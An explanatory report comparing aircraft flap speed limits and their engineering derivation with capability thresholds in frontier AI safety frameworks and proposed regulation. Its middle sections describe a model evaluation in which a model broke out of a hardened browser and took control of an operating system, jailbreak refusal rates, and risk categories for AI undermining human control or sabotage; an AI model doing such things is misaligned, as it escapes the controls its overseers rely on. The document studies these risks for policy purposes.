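# Aircraft flap speed limits as a model for enforcing limits on frontier AI deployment

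## What is a flap speed limit, and what would match it for AI?

A flap speed limit is the highest airspeed at which a pilot may fly an aeroplane with its wing flaps extended to a given position. Engineers calculate the limit from the loads the structure can bear, an aviation regulator approves it, the manufacturer displays it in the cockpit, and the law requires the pilot to obey it. The limit is a single number, so the pilot can check the airspeed indicator at any moment to see whether the aeroplane is within it.

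No limit this exact exists for the most capable AI models. Their developers publish documents describing which abilities would call for stronger precautions, and in June 2026 the head of one leading developer asked the US government to regulate AI models much as it regulates airplanes. How closely a limit on releasing such models could resemble a flap limit depends on the details of both, and it is easier to start with aircraft.

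### What flaps do

The lift of a wing depends on the density of the air (ρ), the airspeed (V), the area of the wing (S) and a coefficient (C) that reflects the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow:

L = ½ρV²SC

Airliner designers shape wings for fast cruising flight, where the aircraft spends most of its time. The same wings produce much less lift at the lower speeds of takeoff and landing. At half the speed and the same angle, a wing produces a quarter of the lift. The pilot can recover some lift by raising the nose, but beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, meaning that air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears.

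Flaps are movable panels along the rear edge of the wing. According to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, extending them increases the wing's curvature and sometimes its area, which adds lift and drag. The aeroplane can then fly more slowly without stalling and descend more steeply without speeding up. Many airliners also have slats, which do a similar job at the front edge.

The force on an extended flap also grows with the square of the aeroplane's speed, so flying 10 per cent faster adds about 21 per cent to it. A pilot who flies too fast with the flaps extended may damage them or lose one or both, according to the glossary entry *maximum flap extended speed* from ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority. Losing one can be worse than losing both, because the two wings then lift unequally and the aeroplane tends to roll. Retracting the flaps is not always safe either.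 SPHAIR, a Swiss training programme for pilots, warns that an aeroplane flying slowly enough to depend on its flaps will stall if the pilot retracts them.

### How the limit reaches the pilot

In the *Definitions and Abbreviations* of the federal aviation regulations, US regulators define the flap extended speed (VFE) as "the highest speed permissible with wing flaps in a prescribed extended position". Under a separate rule, *Flap extended speed*, a manufacturer may not set VFE above the design flap speed (VF), the speed engineers assume when they calculate the loads on extended flaps.

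Each flap position has its own limit. For the Airbus A320, a common short-haul airliner, EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists these in the type certificate data sheet, the public record of what the agency has approved:

| Lever position | VFE (knots) | When crews use it | Slat angle | Flap angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Middle part of the approach | 18° | 0° |
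| 1, at take-off | 215 | Taking off | 18° | 10° |
| 2 | 200 | Taking off or approaching | 22° | 15° |
| 3 | 185 | Taking off, approaching or landing | 22° | 20° |
| Full | 177 | Landing | 27° | 35° (40° with some engines) |

The maximum operating speed of the same aircraft is 350 knots. At that speed the pressure of the oncoming air is roughly four times what it is at 177 knots, so a crew that accelerated to cruising speed with full flap still extended would load the flaps far beyond any designer's safety margin. As partial protection, the A320 automatically retracts its flaps from the take-off setting at 210 knots, five knots below the limit for that setting.

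Light aircraft follow the same pattern with fewer steps. The manual for the Cessna 172R, a four-seat trainer, sets a maximum speed of 110 knots with flaps at 10 degrees and 85 knots with flaps between 10 and 30 degrees (*Airspeed Limitations*, 1996).

Pilots of large aeroplanes read the limits from a placard, a notice fixed in the cockpit stating an operating limit the crew must obey. European rules, starting with EASA's *CS 25.1541 General*, require placards to be conspicuous and hard to erase, disfigure or obscure, and the flap speed placard to be in clear view of each pilot. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has almost the same wording. Under EASA's guidance on airspeed limits in general, a placard is enough for a simple limit, but a complex one should appear automatically on the instrument itself.

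VFE and the other limits on speed, weight and altitude define the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer and the regulator have shown the aircraft to be acceptably safe. Airbus says its operational limits define the envelope for loads in normal operations, with design margins beyond them for abnormal loads. Any flight outside a limit is an exceedance, even if no damage follows. Airbus therefore counts flying above VFE as a "high load event" in itself, as it does exceeding the aircraft's maximum operating speed, which gives an airline a reason to act before anything has visibly broken.

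### The vocabulary of AI limits

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. This definition is awkward for lawmakers because it moves as the technology does, so proposals for legislation tend to use something countable instead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies above a certain size. That figure measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

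Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to customers or to the developer's own staff and systems. Internal use matters because a model that never reaches customers can still speed up the developer's research, act in unintended ways, or become a target for theft. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or should not be deployed. A typical example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers use capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to judge whether it has reached a threshold. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model: checks on who may use it, filters on what it will answer, monitoring, and protection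 against theft of its parameters.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its thresholds and what it will do when it reaches each one. The research group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment. Nine included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting deployment, but only eight included both, and most of those eight stated their thresholds in words rather than numbers. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

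### Amodei's comparison with airplanes

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argued that publishing safety documents was no longer enough and that AI models should face controls similar to aviation's. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so the proposal would bind his own company as well as its competitors.

Until then, Anthropic had supported laws that required little more than disclosure. Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules written then would probably have missed the worst dangers. He thinks the situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

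The essay compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill large numbers of people if somebody designs or operates them badly. Amodei wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The proposal has five elements:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
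- The government could block or deter deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- The testers could be a government agency, as in aviation, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models' parameters against theft and test their own defences regularly.
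- They would also have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

The release of a model that fell short could be "blocked or reversed", so the power would reach models already in use.

Amodei's analogy is to the certification of whole aircraft, and his essay does not mention flaps. Certification determines whether a type of aircraft may enter service, while an operating limit such as VFE restricts how crews may fly it on every flight afterwards. This report uses the comparison with VFE as an analytical tool, and Amodei does not propose it. The comparison is useful because a flap limit is simple enough to trace from the engineering calculation to the penalty, which makes it easier to see which parts an AI version would lack.

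Two reservations in the essay also apply to the narrower comparison. Amodei calls aviation the best analogy only "at the current stage", and expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, posing a threat to humanity as a whole. He gives the example of severe biological risks, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. If he is right, a placard faces a fairly basic difficulty. An operating limit makes sense where use below the limit is acceptable and an occasional exceedance is survivable. With weapons-grade material, governments instead control who may possess it at all.

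The other reservation comes from Anthropic's experience with its own framework. Amodei reports that with a fixed list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were never on the list. Flap limits do not have this problem because air loads do not change from year to year. A published limit for AI would need to be revisable, and any way of revising it could also be used to loosen it.

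### Matching the parts

The table pairs each part of the aircraft practice with its nearest AI counterpart.

| Aircraft | Nearest AI counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Air load on the flap | Harm that use of the model could cause | **Weak.** Engineers can calculate a load. No accepted formula gives the harm. |
| Airspeed | The model's capability in a dangerous field | **Weak.** A pilot reads speed continuously. Evaluators infer capability from a sample of tests. |
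| Flap position | Safeguards in place | Fair. Both change what is permissible, but the strength of a safeguard is itself uncertain. |
| Placard | Thresholds in a frontier safety framework | Fair. Both are public, but the developer writes its own and can rewrite it. |
| Aviation regulator | Government agency or independent evaluator | **Weak in the United States**, where a general power to block a release is still a proposal. |
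| Flight data recorder, which stores speed and other readings | Usage logs and incident reports | **Weak.** Developers hold their own logs, and they have none for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. |

The weakness of the first two pairs matters most, because a placard with a doubtful number is of little use no matter how well a regulator enforces it. The third pair is the most instructive because it concerns the form of the limit rather than its accuracy.

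A flap speed limit depends on the flap position. An A320 flying at 195 knots is within its limit with the flap lever at position 2 but over it at position 3. A speed v is permissible if it does not exceed the limit for the flap position δ, or v ≤ VFE(δ).

Frontier safety frameworks have much the same form. In the versions that METR quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic paired each capability threshold with required safeguards, and OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. One could write this as c ≤ C(s), where c is the model's capability and C(s) is the highest capability that the safeguards s can make acceptable. More flap lowers the permitted speed, whereas stronger safeguards raise the permitted capability, so a model with weak safeguards corresponds to an aeroplane with full flap.

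The analogy is weaker for how an operator can correct a breach. A pilot who is flying too fast can usually slow down within seconds. A developer has no comparable way to lower a finished model's capability, so it has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict who can use the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model lacks even those options, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AI also has no equivalent of the flap lever, which has a few fixed positions that engineers have analysed individually.

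A limit on AI deployment would work only if people could set it, verify it and police it. Setting a limit for an aircraft means reasoning from a load to a speed, and for AI it would mean reasoning from a harm to a level of capability, with a safety margin that outsiders could defend. To verify the limit, someone other than the developer would have to confirm that the threshold is sound, and the developer would have to be able to tell whether a given model exceeds it. Policing it would require detecting breaches and imposing consequences on the company responsible.

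## How is a flap speed limit calculated?

Part 25 of the US federal aviation regulations covers airliners and other large aeroplanes. Under these rules, the manufacturer chooses a design flap speed (VF) for each flap position, calculates the heaviest loads the aeroplane is likely to meet at that speed, and makes the structure strong enough to carry one and a half times those loads. The manufacturer then sets the flap speed limit (VFE) no higher than VF.

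Designers therefore set the speed first and then make the flap strong enough for it, rather than building a flap, finding the speed at which it breaks and setting the limit slightly lower for safety.

### From airspeed to load

Air flowing past an aeroplane exerts a pressure that depends on its density (ρ) and speed (V). Engineers call this the dynamic pressure, q:

q = ½ρV²

To get the load on an extended flap (F), they multiply the dynamic pressure by the area of the flap (Sf) and a load coefficient (Cf):

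F = q × Sf × Cf

The coefficient depends on the flap's shape and angle, and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the coefficient stays the same, the load grows with the square of the speed. At 180 knots at sea level, q is about 5,250 newtons per square metre, so a flap with a coefficient of 1 would carry roughly the weight of half a tonne per square metre.

Air gets thinner with altitude, so an aeroplane flying at the same true speed meets less dynamic pressure higher up, and a limit in true speed would have to change with altitude. Part 25 therefore uses equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure. An airspeed indicator also senses dynamic pressure, so the pilot's reading closely tracks the pressure that loads the flap.

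### Choosing the design flap speed

The rules base VF on the stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aeroplane up. *Design airspeeds* (section 25.335 in the eCFR, the government's current online text of the regulations) gives a minimum multiple of the stall speed for each stage of flight. The table applies those multiples to an imaginary airliner.

| Flap position | Weight | Stall speed (knots) | Minimum multiple | Lowest permissible VF (knots) |
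|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Maximum take-off weight | 130 | 1.6 | 208 |
| Approach | Maximum landing weight | 110 | 1.8 | 198 |
| Landing | Maximum landing weight | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |

At the stall speed VS, the wing has reached its highest lift coefficient (Cmax) and its lift only just equals the aeroplane's weight (W). Rearranging the lift equation, with S as the wing area, gives:

VS = √(2W / ρSCmax)

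Each flap position has its own speed limit for two reasons. Extending the flaps further raises Cmax and so lowers the stall speed, which lets the crew fly more slowly and reduces their need for high speeds. It also increases the load on the flap at a given speed, because a flap at 35 degrees generally meets the air more squarely than one at 10 degrees and so has a higher load coefficient. If the imaginary airliner had a single limit for every position, it would have to be the 180 knots for landing flap. A crew taking off at maximum weight, with a stall speed of 130 knots, would then have 28 knots less room to accelerate before retracting the flaps.

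The multiples are minimums. VF must also exceed the speed that the manufacturer recommends for that stage of flight by enough to allow for "probable variations in control of airspeed" and for the change from one flap position to another. The recommended speeds include those for a balked landing, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Airliners typically approach at around 1.3 times the stall speed, or 130 knots in the example, which is about 50 knots below VF. Pilots are meant to use this margin, because airspeed varies in gusty weather and holding it exactly would take nearly all of the crew's attention.

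The stall speed estimate adds a less visible margin. Section 25.335 requires this estimate to be conservative, which here means high. If engineers estimate the landing stall speed at 103 knots when it is really 100, the lowest permissible VF rises from 180 to about 185 knots and the design load rises by about 6 per cent.

A manufacturer may also choose a higher VF than the rules require. Crews could then extend the flaps earlier, but the flaps and their supports would have to be stronger and probably heavier. The number on a placard is therefore partly a commercial decision, although the rules set a minimum and require the manufacturer to prove whatever speed it chooses.

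### Finding the heaviest load

Engineers must design flaps to withstand harsher conditions at VF than steady flight. Section 25.345 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *High lift devices*, lists these conditions. Several of them use the load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight, expressed in g. An aeroplane in level flight is at 1 g.

The main manoeuvre is to 2.0 g, as when a pilot pulls up or turns until the wings carry twice the aeroplane's weight. Engineers must also assume upward and downward gusts of 25 feet per second, or about 15 knots. At 180 knots such a gust changes the angle of the airflow by nearly 5 degrees. The gust has a prescribed shape, which the FAA's *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999) gives as:

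U = (Uds / 2) × (1 − cos(πs / H))

Here U is the speed of the gust after the aeroplane has flown a distance s into it, Uds is its peak speed of 25 feet per second, and H is 12.5 times the average width of the wing from front to back. If that average width is 4 metres, the gust reaches its peak after 50 metres, which the aeroplane covers in about half a second at 180 knots.

Engineers separately consider a head-on gust, also of 25 feet per second, with the aeroplane at no more than 1 g. At 180 knots, this gust briefly raises the airspeed to about 195 knots and the dynamic pressure by 17 per cent. Engineers must also allow for 1.5 g with landing flap at the maximum take-off weight, as when a crew has to land soon after departure with most of its fuel on board. On propeller aircraft, they must consider the fast air that the propellers blow over the flaps.

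These conditions are milder than those for an aeroplane with its flaps retracted, for which the manoeuvre is at least 2.5 g and the reference gust at cruising speed is 56 feet per second at sea level. They are milder presumably because crews use flaps briefly and fly gently with them extended. If a manufacturer wants crews to use flaps en route, the tougher conditions apply.

The 2.0 g case also assumes that the pilot will not pull more than 2.0 g. At 1.8 times the stall speed, the wing can produce 1.8², or 3.24, times the aeroplane's weight before it stalls. A pilot who pulled up hard enough at exactly VF could therefore exceed the design manoeuvre without exceeding the speed limit. VFE protects the flaps only in combination with other limits, even though it appears by itself on the placard.

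Engineers calculate the loads from all these conditions for each part of the structure. Under section 25.457 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Wing flaps*, the calculations cover the mechanism that moves the flaps and the structure that supports them, and include the loads that occur while the flaps are moving between positions.

### From load to strength

A part's limit load is the largest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. Its ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety*, sets this factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies a different one.

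According to the FAA, the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent changes of shape, and any temporary bending up to that load must not interfere with safe operation. At the ultimate load, it only has to hold for three seconds without failing. A flap that bent permanently at 1.3 times its limit load could therefore comply with the rules, although the airline would probably have to repair it before the next flight.

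The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires manufacturers to validate their method of predicting loads with measurements in flight, unless they can show that the method is reliable. They must also test the strength of the structure unless they can show that analysis alone is reliable. The FAA (2014) amended this second requirement to clarify when tests are necessary and how much load they must apply.

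The last step is to set VFE. Under section 25.1511, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, VFE cannot exceed the VF for the same flap position and engine power. The manufacturer may set VFE lower, which would add another margin, but the section does not require this.

### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer of the imaginary airliner chooses the lowest permissible VF for landing flap, 180 knots, and sets VFE at 180 as well. A crew then lets the speed drift up to 190. If the load coefficient stays the same, the load on the flap rises by about 11 per cent:

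(190 / 180)² ≈ 1.11

By the same reasoning, the load reaches 1.5 times its value at 180 knots when the speed is about 220 knots:

180 × √1.5 ≈ 220

The crew at 190 knots is unlikely to break anything. In smooth, level flight the aeroplane may not even reach the limit load, because the designers allowed for a head-on gust that raises the pressure at 180 knots by 17 per cent. But if the aeroplane meets that gust at 190 knots, its airspeed jumps to about 205 knots and the pressure is around 10 per cent higher than in the designers' gust case.

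The calculation holds the load coefficient constant, but in flight the coefficient changes. A faster aeroplane of the same weight needs less lift from each unit of dynamic pressure, so it flies with its nose lower and the air meets the flap at a different angle. The flaps and wing also bend under load, which can shift the load from one part to another. Some parts might reach their ultimate load below 220 knots and others well above it, so 220 knots is not the real limit, nor is 180 a cautious version of it.

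Even if 220 were accurate, it would be the speed at which the flap had to survive for three seconds. Between the limit load and the ultimate load, the flap might bend permanently, and a bent flap may jam or produce less lift than the one on the other wing. It also matters what the engineers included the factor of safety to cover.

### What the factor of safety is for

The factor of safety has a narrower purpose than its size suggests. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, says that it covers accidental loads above the limit load, the additional bending that those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within manufacturing tolerance. The paper says it does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variations in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as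 misdrilled holes. Engineers have to control these by other means. For material strength, they use values from test programmes with their own statistical criteria.

A pilot who treats the factor of safety as spare speed therefore uses up a reserve that the aeroplane may need for a gust or a thin part. The other margins do not protect an aeroplane that is already above VFE. The cautious stall speed allows for an error in one estimate, and the gap above the approach speed allows for ordinary flying.

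Nobody can treat the ultimate load as the exact point of failure, because structures are often stronger than the rules require and gusts can be stronger than the designers assumed. Zipay and colleagues cite two cases, neither of which involved a flap limit. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes and subjected the people on board to as much as 5 g. The aircraft survived, although the usual limit for an aeroplane of that size is 2.5 g, which makes its ultimate load factor 3.75 g. In March 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that loaded it considerably beyond its design limit.

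The choice of 1.5, rather than 1.4 or 2, is less scientific than one might expect. US engineers in the 1920s nominally used a factor of 2.0, but this relied on optimistic assumptions about how pilots would fly. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history for the US Air Force, describe a 1924 test in which James Doolittle pulled 7.8 g in an Army pursuit aircraft designed for 8.5 g. He came within about 8 per cent of the design load, so the supposed factor of 2.0 was based mostly on opinion. The same history traces the terms "limit" and "ultimate" to 1936, when an Air Corps engineer named Epstein found the existing terms ambiguous and proposed these instead.

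The Air Corps had adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. According to *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), engineers could not justify the figure statistically at the time. They had noticed that aeroplanes with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. Decades of flying have since supported the choice. A safety margin for AI could begin in the same rough way, but it would need a similar record of models operating at a known distance from serious harm, and that record would be hard to collect if the first failure were a catastrophe.

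A simple model in the paper by Zipay and colleagues shows how sensitive safety is to the factor. It assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that every airframe fails at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5 standard deviations, and about 3 load events in a million exceed it. With a factor of 1.4, about 13 in a million do, and the lower factor would save only about 4 per cent of the structure's weight. Real loads do not fit a normal distribution this well, especially at the extremes that matter here, so the ratio between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

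### Credit for automatic devices

Under section 25.335, if a device moves the flaps automatically, as on the A320, or limits the load on them, engineers may choose VF using the combinations of speed and flap position that the device permits. For example, if the device always moves the flaps from full to a smaller angle before the aeroplane reaches 185 knots, engineers do not have to design for full flap at 200 knots.

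For many years, the FAA used special conditions on individual aircraft types to cover failure of the device. In 2024 it added a general rule, section 25.302, to Part 25. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the manufacturer must show that the structure is strong enough both when the system is working and when it has failed, but the factor of safety for the failed case depends on how likely the failure is.

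For the loads at the moment of failure, the factor is 1.5 if the failure has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. It falls to 1.25 for a probability of 1 in a billion. For the rest of the flight, engineers use a different measure:

Q = T × P

Q is the probability of the failure per hour, P, multiplied by the average number of hours the aeroplane then spends in the failed condition, T. The factor is 1.5 when Q is 1 in 100,000 or more, and falls to 1.0 when Q is 1 in a billion. Suppose a device fails once in ten million hours. If the crew learns of the failure at once and lands within an hour, Q is 1 in ten million and the required factor is about 1.25. If the failure stays hidden for an average of 100 hours, Q is 1 in 100,000 and the factor is 1.5. A manufacturer gets much less credit for a device that can fail without anyone noticing. The crew must also receive an indication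 of any failure that reduces the factor below 1.25.

Manufacturers and regulators disagreed about whether to count the rarest single failures. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to exclude any single failure that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable, meaning it is not expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Boeing agreed with the FAA that single failures should count however improbable they seem. The FAA kept them in, saying that it had never accepted a calculation showing a single failure to be extremely improbable and that excluding such failures would reduce safety.

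AI developers face a similar problem when they rely on a filter or monitoring system to make a capable model acceptable. The aviation rule gives credit for a safeguard based on its failure rate, but still requires some strength without it. Applying the rule to AI would require a credible estimate of how often the safeguard fails, including failures nobody has noticed.

### What makes the number possible

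The calculation depends on physics that engineers know well. When they doubt a predicted load, they can measure the real one with instruments on an aeroplane. They can discover which variable matters without waiting for accidents.

They can also repeat the tests. A laboratory can load a flap to its limit load, check whether it has bent, and go on to the ultimate load. Another laboratory with an identical flap should get much the same result. A flap cannot recognise a test and behave differently, and a better method of loading it does not make it stronger.

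The calculation applies to a fixed design. According to Modlin and Zipay, the purpose of a single factor of 1.5 is to hold every copy of a vehicle to the same requirement, and manufacturers rely on quality control to keep the copies alike. If the design changes, the manufacturer has to redo the calculation. For instance, raising the imaginary airliner's maximum landing weight by 10 per cent would raise its stall speed with landing flap from 100 to about 105 knots. The lowest permissible VF would rise from 180 to about 189 knots, and the manufacturer would have to show that the flaps could carry the extra load.

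## How do AI developers decide where a capability threshold lies?

AI developers start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to the abilities a model would need to cause it, whereas aircraft engineers choose a speed and calculate the load it produces. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines each threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The threshold is a written description rather than a number, so someone has to judge whether a given model fits it.

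### The thresholds in 2026

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may, without safeguards, pose "heightened risk of severe harm". The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. In April 2026 Google added a lower set, the Tracked Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated at the same time, describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One tracked level applies to models that could help attackers cause "significant but not severe harm" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another applies to models stealthy and aware enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. Google has set no tracked level for cyberattacks.

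OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while one at the Critical level would create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical one.

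OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that the capability is measurable. It therefore has no High or Critical level for a model's ability to act alone over long periods or to undermine its own safeguards, and studies these as "research categories" instead. This is reasonable, since a threshold is hard to apply without a test, but the limits may miss larger dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

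Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage, and automated research. None is specifically for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should provide a "strong argument" that the model will not cause catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

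Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The old wording concerned significant help to attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, paraphrases the new wording as requiring that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The limit may have risen, since replacing the best experts sounds harder than helping a competent team, but the difference between two written thresholds can't be calculated the way the difference between two airspeeds can.

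The three companies also describe similar dangers differently. These are their thresholds for helping less skilled attackers make biological or chemical weapons:

| Developer and threshold | Who receives the help | What the help leads to | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Critical Capability Level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
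| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The creation of known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |

A model that helped a novice make a known poison capable of killing a few dozen people might reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's critical level. Unlike AI developers, aircraft manufacturers that choose different flap speeds still express them in knots and prove them under the same rules.

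### From a cyberattack to a safeguard

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example to trace in full because a model has reached it. The threat is that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. OpenAI considers attacks most serious when they use unknown flaws or new methods, because such attacks are unpredictable.

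OpenAI derived two alternative descriptions of a Critical model from this threat. The first is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The last step is to specify safeguards. OpenAI had described standards for security and protection against misuse for High models, but not for Critical models, and it called for halting further development of Critical models until it had specified some.

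On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but let other work continue. Eleven days later, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting that framework.

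OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

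OpenAI released the model two days later with new safeguards, including the monitoring for unauthorised actions described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The sequence took 27 days.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting while it was still unsure, but at least two steps depended on judgement. Somebody had to decide that the published examples, which involve a browser and an operating system, amounted to "many" critical systems, and that the safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk. In one set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one layer of protection, but OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum rate that Astra had to achieve. The company judged how strong the safeguards should be after it had built the model, which is like working out how strong a flap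 should be after the aeroplane has reached the speed.

### Computing power, capability and risk

A limit on AI could apply to the computing power that goes into a model, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and Anthropic's legislative proposal uses the same number. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

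operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text) is just above the threshold. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and an inspector with access to the records could repeat the calculation.

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to get more capability from the same computing power. In an illustrative example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, so a model with the same capability would fall below the threshold without being any safer. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could also produce new abilities with less training.

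Computing power is therefore a better test of which models the rules cover than of what those models may do. It is more like the boundary that puts large aeroplanes under Part 25 than like VFE. OpenAI uses it in roughly this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, uses legal thresholds for computing power, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

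Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but they leave out the circumstances in which people use the model. Google says the remaining risk depends on, among other things, how well the safeguards work, how widely it deploys the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. Two models with identical abilities could pose very different risks if one had a hundred vetted users and the other had a hundred million anonymous ones.

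Risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, reflects all of this. It is what regulators and the public care about, and it is by far the hardest of the three to estimate.

### Putting a number on risk

Campos and colleagues offer the most developed proposal in these sources for a numerical limit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses their approach as a benchmark. A developer would first state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then choose measurable indicators of danger, such as a score on a capability test, and of how well its safeguards work. If the danger indicator reached a certain value, the developer would have to bring the safeguard indicator to a corresponding value or pause. An analysis of how harm might occur would justify each pair of values.

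The proposal would expose a choice that developers now make implicitly. A company that deploys a model has accepted some level of risk. If the company never states that level, outsiders cannot criticise the level or notice when it rises.

A simple calculation shows what blocks the idea. Expected deaths per year from one kind of misuse are roughly:

R = A × B × P × D

A is the number of attempts per year, B the share that get past the safeguards, P the increase in the chance of success that the model provides, and D the number of deaths if an attempt succeeds. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to use a model for a biological attack, one in ten gets past the safeguards, the model raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people:

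20 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 100 deaths per year

These figures are invented, and real estimates would not be much firmer. If each of the first three could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be from about 4 to 2,700 deaths. A regulator with a limit of 50 deaths could not tell whether the model complied. Capability tests would help estimate P, but they reveal little about how many people will try.

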